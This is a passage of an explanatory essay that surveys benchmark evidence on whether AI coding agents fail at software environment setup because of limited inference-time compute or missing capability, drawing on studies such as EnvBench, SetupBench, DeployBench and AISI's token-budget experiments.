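# Whether AI Agents Need Human-Built Scaffolding for Environment Setup Because They Lack Compute or Capabilities

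## What environment setup involves and what people still supply

Environment setup is the work of preparing a machine so that someone can build, run and test a given software project. Almost every project needs a particular version of a programming language, packages that other people wrote, and often a database or another program running alongside it. Programmers do this work whenever they take up an unfamiliar project, and it can be slow. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) cites research in which people found setup the hardest part of reproducing results in natural language processing and said it could take several hours. It also cites a survey in which 68% of developers called incomplete documentation of installation and release a significant issue.

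AI systems that write and repair code need a working environment too, because they cannot test their changes without one. People often set it up for them or write software that guides them through the setup. The question here is why they still need this help, and stating it precisely requires a few terms.

A *model* is a trained language model. It reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its internal numbers, the weights, stay fixed once training ends. An *agent* is a model in a loop. The model writes a command, software runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command, until the job ends or reaches a limit. The *harness* is the software that runs the commands, manages what the model sees of its earlier work, and may prescribe how the work should be done. *Scaffolding* is everything people build so that an agent can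 work, including the harness, ready-made environments, setup scripts and instructions.

*Inference-time compute* is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Researchers usually count it in tokens, and an agent's *token budget* is the maximum number of tokens it may read and write in total on one task.

Agents may need human-built scaffolding because they get too little inference-time compute. In that case, the same model would complete many of the setups it now fails if it could read more files, try more repairs or start again more often. Alternatively, models may lack abilities that more compute would not supply. A model with such a gap would keep failing at a feasible setup at any practical compute budget and under any reasonable harness. Both explanations could be true of the same agent on different projects.

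### One setup from start to finish

DataHub, an open-source catalogue of an organisation's data, is a useful example because it mixes three families of software: services in Java, tools in Python, and a web frontend that depends on Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HerAgent*, use it to show how a setup goes wrong. (HerAgent is their harness for setup work.)

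Setup usually starts on a Linux machine with very little installed. System packages come first, including the compilers and download tools that later steps rely on. Language runtimes come next, and the right versions depend on the revision of the project being set up. DataHub's current developer's guide, for example, lists Java 21, Node 22 and Python 3.11, while its guide for version 1.1.0 lists Java 17, Node 22 and Python 3.10. Instructions that were correct for one release can therefore be wrong for another.

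Setup next requires the project's dependencies, the packages its code calls. Each package can require others, and all the versions must be compatible. DataHub's developers handle this with lock files, which record the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency of the Java build. Many projects have no such record, so whoever does the setup must work out a compatible set from a list of loose requirements.

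Services are programs that must be running while the project runs. DataHub has a command that starts its whole stack in containers, which are isolated bundles of files and settings that behave much like small separate machines. Other projects need someone to create and fill a database first. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Moghaddam, 2025), a set of 93 setup tasks, covers five database engines and includes some tasks in which several services have to work together. The next step after services is to install the test tools, such as pytest for Python. The last step is to check the setup by building the project, starting it and running its tests.

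The agent in Li and colleagues' example took fourteen commands to get that far, in a slightly different order. Commands 1 to 3 installed system and language dependencies. Commands 4 to 10 started the local services and set up Node and its package manager, Yarn. The agent successfully installed Node 17 at command 7. Commands 11 and 12 installed the frontend's packages. Commands 13 and 14 were meant to check that the frontend would start, and it failed at command 14.

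The cause was OpenSSL, the encryption library inside Node. DataHub's frontend bundled its JavaScript files with a version of webpack that relied on an old hashing method. Li and colleagues write that OpenSSL 3, which ships with Node 17, removes that method. More precisely, according to Griggs's release notes, *Node v17.0.0 (Current)*, OpenSSL 3 blocks certain older algorithms by default, and a command-line option restores them as a temporary workaround. According to a comment in a GitHub code review, the algorithm webpack needed was MD4, and newer versions of webpack include their own copy of it. In the bug report, GitHub's *nodejs 17*, webpack's developers recommended the same command-line option and declined to change the older webpack 4.

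An older Node, the compatibility option, or a newer webpack, if it worked with the rest of the frontend, could have fixed the problem in a few commands at most. The hard part is connecting an error at command 14, webpack's obscure line about "digital envelope routines", with a choice made seven commands earlier that looked fine at the time. A simple rule such as "prefer an older Node" would not carry over to the next revision, since DataHub's current guide lists a Node newer than 17.

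Li and colleagues point out that a package manager, the program that fetches and installs packages, can report that a package was installed. It cannot confirm that the version was right or that the package will be compatible with others installed later. Only a check of the whole project can confirm those things, and it can run only at or near the end of setup. In the DataHub case, undoing the last command before the failure would have left the wrong version of Node in place, along with the packages installed under it.

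While choosing projects for their benchmark, Eliseeva and colleagues tested how often plain scripts could complete these stages without a model. The scripts read a project's configuration files, installed the version of Python or Java specified there, and, for Python projects, also ran the usual package manager. They set up 62 of 391 Python projects (about 16%) and 309 of 977 Java or Kotlin projects (about 32%). The researchers had already removed projects with several competing configuration files, so the success rate across all projects could well be lower. Most projects therefore need a person or an agent to read error messages and make decisions.

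### When a setup counts as finished

Researchers disagree about what the final check should test. A script that ends without an error returns an exit code of zero, but it can still leave the project unusable. Eliseeva and colleagues check more than the exit code. For Python, they use a program that reads the code without running it and counts the imports that fail because a package is missing. For Java and Kotlin, they try to compile the project. They chose these checks because they are light enough to apply to 994 projects, and they concede that the checks miss faults that appear only when the software runs.

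*EnvPilot* (2026) objects to this omission because an evaluator cannot know that the environment supports the project without running tests. Its own benchmark requires the agent to run at least one of the project's test suites. *SetupX* (2026) uses a rubric of five checks: whether the copy of the code is intact, whether the project installs in a form that developers can edit, whether its modules are available, whether the dependencies are consistent with one another, and whether pytest can find the tests, which is a weaker condition than passing them.

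The choice of check matters for any claim about what agents can do. If the check had only confirmed that Node was present and the frontend's packages were installed, the DataHub machine would have passed with Node 17.

### The kinds of help that "scaffolding" covers

At a minimum, people supply *the basic loop and its tools*. Every agent needs some loop, so "without scaffolding" can only mean with very little of it. Eliseeva and colleagues tested such an agent, whose only tool ran commands in a Linux shell. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on repairing code, gives every model the same minimal loop and prompts, because elaborate prompts, retries and picking the best of several attempts can heavily influence a score and obscure how much of it is due to the model.

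People may also write *a procedure for setup*. For example, the code that Badertdinov and colleagues used to prepare their own tasks has a model pick out the files likely to contain installation instructions and turn them into a structured recipe. The code then runs the recipe and returns any error logs for correction. People decided the order of these steps, and the model does the reading and writing within them. HerAgent also follows a set procedure, which divides the job into stages, checks each one, and can go back to the state before an earlier stage.

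*A prepared environment* is one in which part or all of the setup is already done. It is usually a container image, a stored copy of a complete file system with the software installed. In commercial use it can also be a script. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) describes a file in which project owners list steps for installing tools and dependencies on the machine GitHub's agent will use. These steps run before the agent starts. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* explains that the agent can find and install dependencies itself by trial and error, but that this can be "slow and unreliable". This is a useful admission from a vendor, but it does little to show whether the agent lacks tokens or ability, since either shortage could make it look slow and unreliable.

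A model can prepare the environment instead of a person. *Terminal-World* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs one model to install system packages, runtimes and libraries for another agent, but not to work on the task itself. But the first model starts on a machine that already has Python, Node, Java and a C compiler.

The last kind of help is *access*: passwords and keys, permission to reach parts of the internet, paid accounts, and suitable hardware. GitHub warns that its agent may be unable to download a project's private dependencies, and in Microsoft's *Customizing, extending, and validating the Copilot coding agent*, people supply secrets and tools in advance. DataHub's guide for version 1.1.0 calls for at least 8 GB of memory for the containers when the tests run, so setup on a machine with less may fail however good the model is. That is a shortage of computing resources, but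 not of inference-time compute. Li and colleagues say that the four benchmarks they used may not represent environments that need private credentials, paid services or graphics processors, so the published results are little evidence of how agents would perform there.

A company that gives its agent a password or a finished container image is providing scaffolding in both cases, but only the image replaces work the agent might have done itself.

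### Prepared environments in coding benchmarks

The best-known scores for coding agents come from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source projects. The agent gets a report and a snapshot of the code and must write a fix that passes the project's tests. According to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), each task also comes with an executable environment that contains the project, its dependencies, the test commands and the scoring scripts. Someone chose the software versions in advance, so the agent would not run into the Node 17 problem.

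People did much of that work by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues report that SWE-bench and a similar collection, SWE-Gym, relied on manual curation to configure an environment for each project, which tended to limit such collections to a few well-known projects. SWE-bench Verified, the subset that human reviewers checked, has 500 tasks from only 12 projects. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* also criticizes the effort this takes and notes that the environments have to be historically accurate, so a repair from several years ago needs the packages of that time.

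Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, object that benchmarks like SWE-bench ignore environment configuration. SWE-bench scores therefore don't measure how well an agent handles setup, though an agent that scores well may also be good at installing software, since both jobs involve reading error messages.

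A fixed image guarantees that every model in a comparison starts from the same machine, so the use of prepared images does not prove that agents cannot manage without them. Benchmarks for setup itself also fix the starting point, but they prepare less of it. Eliseeva and colleagues give every method the same base image with a minimal set of tools, so that differences in the starting system do not affect the comparison, and Kuang and colleagues start their agents with Python and a package manager installed. *DeployBench* (2026) notes that another benchmark, ResearchEnvBench, supplies containers with graphics processor drivers already installed. Someone setting up research code on a new machine would have to install those drivers too. The tasks used by Arora and colleagues are closer to the full job, since they begin in a bare Linux sandbox.

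## How well agents set up environments

Asking why agents need help with setup assumes that they cannot do it alone, which was true in 2025 for most of the projects researchers tried. By late 2026, it is still true for some kinds of project but doubtful for others. Whether agents can do it alone also depends a good deal on what counts as a finished setup.

### Scores from 2025

Eliseeva and colleagues released EnvBench, their set of 994 projects, in March 2025. It contains 329 Python projects and 665 in Java or Kotlin, which run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o did best in a plain loop with a Linux shell, where it set up 29.47% of the JVM projects and 6.69% of the Python projects. When it had to write the whole setup script at once, without running anything, it set up 8.57% of the JVM projects and 5.47%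 of the Python projects. Running commands and reading the errors therefore helped a great deal on JVM projects but very little on Python ones.

The 6.69% success rate understates the agent's ability, because Eliseeva and colleagues had already removed the projects that their plain scripts could set up. If the agent could have set those up too, which seems likely, its success rate across the whole pool would have been about 21% for Python and 52% for the JVM. The Python check also fails a project for a single unresolved import anywhere in the code, and the researchers acknowledge that some projects may be impossible to set up. Even at 21%, GPT-4o would still have failed on nearly four in five Python projects.

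Arora and colleagues followed in July 2025 with SetupBench, which uses one fixed command to check whether each task succeeded. They tested OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent. Depending on the model, it completed 38.9% to 57.4% of the tasks that involve setting up a whole project and 20.0% to 53.3% of those that involve a local database. Li and colleagues attribute the 57.4% to Claude 4 Sonnet and give 46.3% for GPT-4.1.

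*Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) contains 334 issues, mostly bug reports and the like, from 40 projects in nine programming languages. For each issue, the agent gets the project, a description of the problem and the correct fix. It must build a container in which the project runs, and write a test that fails on the original code and passes once the fix is applied. Ten models using SWE-Builder, a harness for this kind of work, succeeded on between 17.17% (GPT-OSS-20B) and 37.72% (DeepSeek-v3.1) of the issues. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 35.53%.

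Those numbers cover both setup and test writing. For 67 of the 334 issues, a standard command such as "pip install" was enough to produce a runnable environment, but the models in SWE-Builder still solved only 39.10% of these issues on average. Fu and colleagues found that about 36% of attempts failed because the container would not build, about 18% because the test script was missing or would not run, and about 13% because the test wrongly passed on the unfixed code. They call environment construction the primary bottleneck. It was the most common single failure, but the two kinds of test failure together were nearly as common. The average score was 30.58%, so if the container built in the remaining 64% of attempts, agents built one about twice as often as they solved the issue.

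### Research code in 2026

Code that accompanies research papers tends to be harder to set up because it often needs graphics processors (GPUs) and components compiled for one specific combination of software versions.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents set up environments for 44 AI research projects dating from January 2024 or later. Each agent started in a container that had drivers for two Nvidia GPUs but no machine-learning software. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GLM-4.7, and the NexAU agent framework with a version of DeepSeek-V3.1. Codex and Claude Code are general-purpose coding agents, so testing them comes fairly close to testing agents without setup scaffolding.

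After each run, the researchers applied a series of hidden checks. The machine-learning software could detect the GPU in 79.5% to 93.2% of the projects, depending on the agent. The project's own training or inference program ran on one GPU in only 41.9% to 48.8% of the projects that support this, and on several GPUs at once in 34.4% to 37.5%. Even a minimal run on a CPU worked in only 51.7% to 58.6% of the projects that allow one.

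*DeployBench*, which appeared in June 2026, gives an agent a paper, its code and a new virtual machine that lacks even the GPU drivers. The agent may not use Docker, the most common tool for building containers. A hidden check then runs a small version of one of the paper's experiments, such as training a model for a single pass through the data, and inspects the output. The 51 papers date from 2008 to 2025 and cover AI, computer systems and scientific computing. The researchers first tried every experiment themselves and dropped those they could not reproduce, so every task is feasible, but the agent has only 10 to 60 minutes, depending on the task.

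All five models worked in OpenHands. GPT-5.3-Codex did best, solving 51.0% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close with 47.1%. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved 27.5%, while GPT-5.4-Mini (7.8%) and Grok-4.20 (11.8%) solved far fewer. They did not all solve the same tasks. The published breakdown by difficulty implies that 32 of the 51 tasks (63%) were solved by at least one model, which leaves 19 feasible tasks that none of them completed.

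### How the success check moves the score

The checks in these studies range from a quick scan of the code to a real experiment. Other papers from 2026 fall between these extremes. *RAT* (2026) presents a setup agent and a benchmark that covers several languages. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests agents on 200 Python projects. *FDE-Bench* (2026) covers deployment, which means configuring a finished application to run as a service for its users.

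| What counts as success | Where researchers use it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A code analyser finds no missing imports | Eliseeva and colleagues, for Python | Wrong versions, compiled parts that fail to load, services that are not running |
| The build or install command finishes without an error | Eliseeva and colleagues, for the JVM; *RAT*, for Java, Rust and JavaScript | Faults that appear only when the program starts |
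| The test tool can find the project's tests | Pan and colleagues | Tests that then fail, for instance because a database is missing |
| Tests pass | *RAT* and Pan and colleagues, as a share of all tests | Features that no test covers |
| A new test fails before a fix and passes after it | Fu and colleagues | Anything outside that test |
| The project's own program or experiment runs | Wang and colleagues; *DeployBench* | Longer or larger runs |
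| The service has the right number of running copies, can be reached, reports its health and raises alerts | *FDE-Bench* | Faults in the application code, which stays fixed |

The best evidence about checks comes from studies that apply several to the same finished environments. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 tied for the best score on GPU detection (93.2%) but had the worst score of the four agents on running the project's program on the GPU (41.9%). Codex left the fewest imports unresolved but scored worst on GPU detection. Ranking the agents by a quick check would have picked the wrong one for running the code.

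A check that takes little compute can be too strict as well as too lenient. Codex left 23.6% of all imports unresolved, while the program ran on one GPU in 44.2% of the eligible projects. Unless the missing imports were all in projects that failed, some of the working environments would have failed EnvBench's Python check. Programs can run with imports missing because they often contain imports for optional features that a given user never uses.

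The check in *RAT* for JavaScript projects is too lenient. It requires only that "npm install" or "yarn install" finish without an error, so it would have passed DataHub's frontend with the wrong version of Node.

Pan and colleagues report that Graph2Env, their setup agent, built a working environment for 81.0% of the projects, by a standard that requires the test tool to at least find the tests. They also report that 59.3% of tests passed. Because the first figure is a share of projects and the second a share of tests, the 22-point gap is only a rough indication of how much can go wrong after the tests are found.

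Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvAgent* that a stricter check can also reverse the ranking of two models. They ran Codex with each model on 54 projects. GPT-4.1-mini produced 28 container images that would build and start, while the larger GPT-4.1 produced 21. They then adjusted for quality using 2,108 checks of details such as tool versions and whether build commands worked. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scored 26.15 out of 100 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 22.31.

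Which language is easiest to set up depends on how success is checked. In EnvBench, JVM projects look far easier than Python ones, but Fu and colleagues found Python among the best languages and Java among those with higher failure rates. EnvBench requires only that a JVM project compile, whereas Fu and colleagues require a test that runs, and Python's testing tools are more uniform than most. The two benchmarks also filtered their projects differently, so the check may not fully explain the difference.

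### Why the scores do not form a trend line

Changes in the best scores over time are not good evidence that agents got better or worse, because the projects, checks, harnesses and time limits all changed along with the models. The best score was 6.69% for Python in March 2025, 57.4% that July, 37.72% in December, 48.8% for a single-GPU run in March 2026 and 51.0% in June.

In *EnvPilot*, a setup-specific agent succeeded on 75.00% of 112 tasks in nine languages, about twice the best score in Multi-Docker-Eval, which also covers nine languages. But EnvPilot's agent only has to run tests that the project already contains, with a language model judging from the results whether it has done so, while agents in Multi-Docker-Eval have to write a new test that distinguishes broken code from fixed code. The two studies also used different harnesses, so the scores don't show how much of the difference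 is progress.

It is fairer to compare models over time on the same tasks, with the same check and harness. Li and colleagues' setup harness, HerAgent, solved 70.4% of SetupBench's 54 repository tasks with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and 90.7% with GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Both figures count a task as solved if any of three attempts works. In single rounds, the older model solved 48.1% to 64.8% and the newer one 68.5% to 75.9%. So models improved at setup over those eleven months, at least inside this harness.

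### Newer models in general-purpose harnesses

There is little direct evidence on whether current models in general-purpose harnesses still need setup scaffolding. Nobody appears to have published scores on SetupBench, ResearchEnvBench or DeployBench for Claude Opus 5, or for models of similar strength, in such a harness. Most published failures come from models that users can now replace with better ones.

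In Cheng and colleagues' study, plain Codex and Claude Code produced images that would build and start for 37.0% to 51.9% of the 54 projects. These figures are poor evidence of what agents can do today, because the study deliberately used older models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5). The researchers wanted to measure what their own harness added, and they reasoned that a powerful model could make up for a weak harness and obscure the harness's effect, so the choice was sensible for their purpose. The plain agents also finished in 23 to 84 seconds on average, which leaves little time to build an image, read the errors and try again.

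DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 47.1% success rate on DeployBench is the clearest exception. The model came out after March 2026 and worked in OpenHands, without a harness built for setup, on tasks that the researchers knew to be feasible. The result is evidence that a recent model in an ordinary harness can still fail often on research code, but it covers only one model on one benchmark, and a stronger model was available by the autumn.

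Evidence on Python projects points the other way. Claude Code, with no setup-specific harness, built a working environment for 71.5% of the 200 projects that Pan and colleagues tested. The best of the three earlier systems in the comparison that people had built specifically for setup reached only 52.5%, though the newer Graph2Env reached 81.0%. The projects are probably harder than average, because Pan and colleagues gave preference to ones that a screening agent could not set up within ten steps.

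The same researchers also used Claude Code to establish how many tests each project contains, so that an agent could not look good by finding only half of them. They had Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 try to set up each project three times. They accepted an environment only if the agent had left the project's code unchanged and repeated searches found the same tests, and they used the largest count as the reference. By this account, a general-purpose agent with a current model produced at least one acceptable environment for every project in the benchmark.

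That isn't a 100% success rate, because a project on which all three attempts failed would have had no reference number and could hardly have stayed in the benchmark. The agent also needed only one success in three, and finding tests is easier than passing them. Still, the researchers had picked these projects for being awkward, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents lack the basic ability to set up Python software.

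A smaller piece of evidence comes from *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), in which agents reran the analyses behind published papers. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, fixed compatibility and environment problems without being told to. Codex did not do this consistently. With the same prompt, it averaged 47.2% on the tasks, though this score measures how well it reproduced the findings rather than how well it set up environments. The difference in behavior suggests that some general-purpose agents fix a broken environment on their own, while others need instructions to do so.

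### Which setups agents can now do

General-purpose agents can now usually install ordinary open-source Python projects and find their tests if they have more than one attempt. It is less clear whether they succeed reliably the first time. Even with a harness to guide it, GPT-5.4 failed roughly a quarter or more of SetupBench's repository tasks in each round.

Other languages are harder to judge because the best comparison uses models from 2025. Fu and colleagues' agents solved 54.50% of the issues in Go, whose standard tools record a project's dependencies and run its tests in a uniform way. In PHP they solved only 27.56%, though they submitted an answer in 46.00% of cases, often because they mistook installed packages for a working environment. They also failed more often in C, C++, Java and Rust, where projects often depend on compilers and system libraries that no package list mentions.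 Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but a test of Python projects cannot show whether they have.

Agents still often fail to set up research code, with a capable model solving only 51.0% of DeployBench's tasks even though they are feasible. Results varied by model and type of task. GPT-5.3-Codex did about equally well on AI papers (52.0%) and computer systems papers (52.6%), while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 32.0% of the first group and 63.2% of the second. The models averaged 24.0% on the five tasks that require compiling a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and starting it in a virtual machine. All five models also did worse on projects from before 2020, which often require adapting old code to modern compilers and libraries. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 40.0% of these and 53.7% of the newer ones, but there were only ten older projects, so its gap amounts to one or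 two tasks.

There is almost no recent evidence on whether agents can set up filled databases or several cooperating services on their own. In 2025, OpenHands solved at most 53.3% of SetupBench's local database tasks. Li and colleagues' much higher scores with GPT-5.4 cover only the benchmark's 54 repository tasks, not the other 39, which include the database tasks.

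## The explanation from inference-time compute

If an agent fails to set up a project once and succeeds the next time with the same model, it probably did not lack the ability. This happens often. GPT-5.4, for instance, solved considerably more of SetupBench's repository tasks when it had three attempts than it did in any one round. People who blame a shortage of compute can argue from results like these:

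1. Setting up a project takes many rounds of trying something, reading the error and repairing it.
2. Researchers and companies stop agents after a fixed number of steps, minutes or tokens, and often allow only one attempt.
3. Agents succeed more often when they have a larger budget.
4. Therefore, agents fail at many setups because of the budget and would complete them with a larger one.

All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because success might rise steeply between a tiny budget and an ordinary one and then hardly rise at all. The conclusion follows only if success is still rising by a useful amount at the budgets setup agents already have.

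The first premise has good support. Pan and colleagues point out that some requirements become visible only when something runs. Installing a package may reveal that a compiler is missing, and installing the compiler may reveal that a system library is missing too. Once the test tool can find the tests, they may turn out to need a database. An agent cannot plan for all of these requirements in advance, so each hidden layer adds at least one more round. In *BootstrapAgent* (2026), removing a setup agent's ability to repair its work from error logs cut its success rate by 55.0 to 69.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. That experiment compares some repair with none, though, so it doesn't show that agents need more repair than they usually get.

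Limits on setup agents are also common. The agents in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) were limited to 60 steps and 45 minutes, and those in *EvoConfig* (2026) to 100 rounds and two hours. Li and colleagues describe an earlier setup agent, Installamatic, that could repair its work only twice.

In a 2025 online discussion, one commenter made the compute argument about agents in general, saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro, and perhaps even older models, could already support very reliable agents if given a better harness and more inference-time compute. The commenter suggested having a small model check whether the main model had used each part of its source material, and generating several new answers whenever it had not. This was a prediction without measurements. It also combines two remedies that experiments have to separate, since the checking procedure is part of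 the harness and generating more answers uses more compute.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes a more limited claim in *More compute, more capability*. It says that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent may fail because its budget was too small rather than because it lacked the capability. This claim does not establish how many failures are due to small budgets.

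### Ways of spending more compute

Researchers distinguish *serial* compute, which goes into one long attempt, from *parallel* compute, which they divide among several separate attempts at the same task. In the DataHub example, a serial agent would keep working on the machine with the wrong version of Node until it found the cause. Parallel agents would each begin on a clean machine, and one might happen to choose an older Node from the start.

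The simplest serial method is to let the model reason for longer before it acts. This helps if the model already has the information it needs, but reasoning can't reveal which system library is missing from a machine. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. At 5,000 tokens, reasoning alone solved 73.3% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model got feedback and revised its code solved 93.3%. At 1,000 tokens, the loop did slightly worse than reasoning (57.8% against 60.0%), presumably because the model had too few tokens to use the feedback. These tasks are much smaller than a software setup, but setup also depends heavily on feedback from the machine.

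A longer attempt also allows more repairs, but the extra steps help only if the agent can still use what it learned in earlier ones. A long attempt produces more text than fits in the model's *context window*, the limited amount it can take in at once, and a long installation log uses up a lot of that space. Harnesses deal with this by *compaction*, which replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. A summary can leave out a detail the agent needs, and agents overlook earlier evidence even without compaction. Pan and colleagues give an example in which a project's code imports a module called "docx", which comes from a package called "python-docx". Repo2Run, an earlier setup agent, lost track of what the project's dependency list had shown and installed the wrong package.

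Parallel attempts avoid this problem because each begins with an empty record. *SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) cites earlier work in which each doubling of the number of attempts increased success at software repair by about the same amount. Someone then has to choose among the results, which is easy only if a reliable test exists.

*Resubmission* is a serial method in which the agent submits an answer and may then submit another, sometimes after learning that the first was wrong. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model trained to recover from failed attempts solved 52.8% of a set of software tasks within two attempts and 70.7% within eleven, with smaller gains toward the end. The base model, without that training, reached only 61.1%. The benefit of extra attempts therefore depends partly on the model's weights, which makes the compute and capability explanations harder to separate.

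### AISI's budget curves

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, tested what happens when agents get far more tokens than usual. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six ran in the same simple harness.

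Two of the five benchmarks involve software. The researchers used 86 varied command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.0 and 100 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. The other three benchmarks are FrontierMath (12 advanced mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert-level questions) and the hard part of HealthBench (100 medical conversations). The researchers also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the number of models to 12.

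Each run had a budget of 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. The harness compacted the running record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, but the harness ended the run if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

Each model ran ten times on every task, five times under each of two conditions. In the *no-feedback* condition, the agent received only confirmation that its answer had been saved and a suggestion to refine it or try something else. In the *oracle* condition, the agent also learned whether its answer was right, and the run ended once the answer was right.

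From these runs the researchers drew budget curves, which show the success rate as a function of the tokens used. For each run i, they recorded the final score s (1 if any submission was correct, otherwise 0) and the number of tokens κ that the agent had used when it first achieved that score. The run's value at a budget of t tokens is then

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

A run that first solved its task after 3 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2 million tokens and as a success at 3 million or more. The budget curve shows the share of all runs that count as successes at each budget.

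Such a curve can never fall, because a correct answer still counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one. This makes the no-feedback results look better than they would be in practice, since a real user would not know which submission to keep. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or only the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that reached a correct answer tended to keep it.

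To measure whether a curve was still rising at the largest budget, the cap, they calculated

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2),

where y is the success rate in percent. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.301, converts it to the gain that a tenfold increase would bring at the same rate. Suppose an agent solves 70.0% of tasks with 5 million tokens and 71.5% with 10 million. Then g = 1.5 / 0.301, or about 5 percentage points per tenfold increase.

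McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak if g is below 1, meaning that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. Each TerminalBench curve is based on 430 runs (five for each of 86 tasks), so two late successes are enough to exceed this very low threshold. All six models exceeded it on TerminalBench, while the results on SWE-Bench Pro were mixed.

### What the larger budgets added

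The table gives the average gains across the six models. "Usual budget" is the upper end of what published evaluations allow. The gain from resubmission is the rise from the agents' first answer to the best level they reached.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 points | +10.4 points |
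| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 points | +14.4 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 points | +6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 points | +17.3 points |

HealthBench scores rose only 0.3 points from a much larger increase in tokens. The two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, are the closest to environment setup, and the extra tokens raised their scores very little. But their token budgets also increased by small amounts, which differed between the two. The gains work out to about 9 points per tenfold increase in tokens on TerminalBench, with a wide spread between models, and about 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro. At 10 million tokens, scores were still rising slowly on TerminalBench but had almost stopped rising on SWE-Bench Pro.

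Resubmission helped much more. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents got 90% of the benefit within three or four submissions. Nearly all of the benefit must have come within the first 16 million tokens, since tokens beyond that added almost nothing. An evaluation that accepts only one answer would miss this benefit, however large its token budget. Telling agents whether they were right made a modest difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where they gained 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. On TerminalBench, they gained 12.4 points with feedback and 8.4 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

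How runs ended is perhaps the most direct evidence on whether the budget caused the failures. In the oracle condition, 31.3% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro failed, but only 0.3% of all runs failed by running out of tokens. In the other failures, the agent kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer. On TerminalBench, 34.2% of runs failed, and 13.2% of all runs failed by running out of tokens. So at these generous budgets, a lack of tokens could explain at most about two in five failures on TerminalBench and one in a hundred on SWE-Bench Pro, since some of the agents that ran out would have failed anyway.

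Splitting a fixed token budget among ten parallel attempts, rather than using it all on one long attempt, raised the success rate from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts worked. One long attempt did better until the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens on TerminalBench and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, probably because they wasted less of a long attempt.

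AISI's cybersecurity results are more favourable to the compute explanation. On a set of 71 short hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and according to AISI about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million. In a longer exercise called The Last Ones, the agent has to get through a simulated company network in 32 steps, and models finished only with budgets of at least 30 million. But one of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped improving at a low level even as its budget grew, which McFadyen and colleagues attribute to a probable lack of capability.

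### Why AISI also reports a gain of 25%

In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are much smaller because they are measured from 7.3 and 16 million tokens, by which point the agents have already made most of the improvement that AISI counts from 1 million. AISI doesn't specify whether it means 25 percentage points or 25% of the starting score, but the explanation is the same in either case.

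The fairer starting point is less obvious. TerminalBench has time limits instead of token limits, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own agents had used by the time those limits would have stopped them. The limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, which gave estimates of about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks fall nearer the low end of the range, and measuring from 7.3 million tokens probably understates how much the ordinary limits reduce an agent's performance.

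SWE-Bench Pro evaluations have a similar spread, allowing between 50 and 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. (A turn is one action by the agent and the response to it.) With a limit of 50 turns, an evaluation could miss a good deal of an agent's ability, but by 250 turns the agent has shown nearly all the ability that this harness could bring out.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

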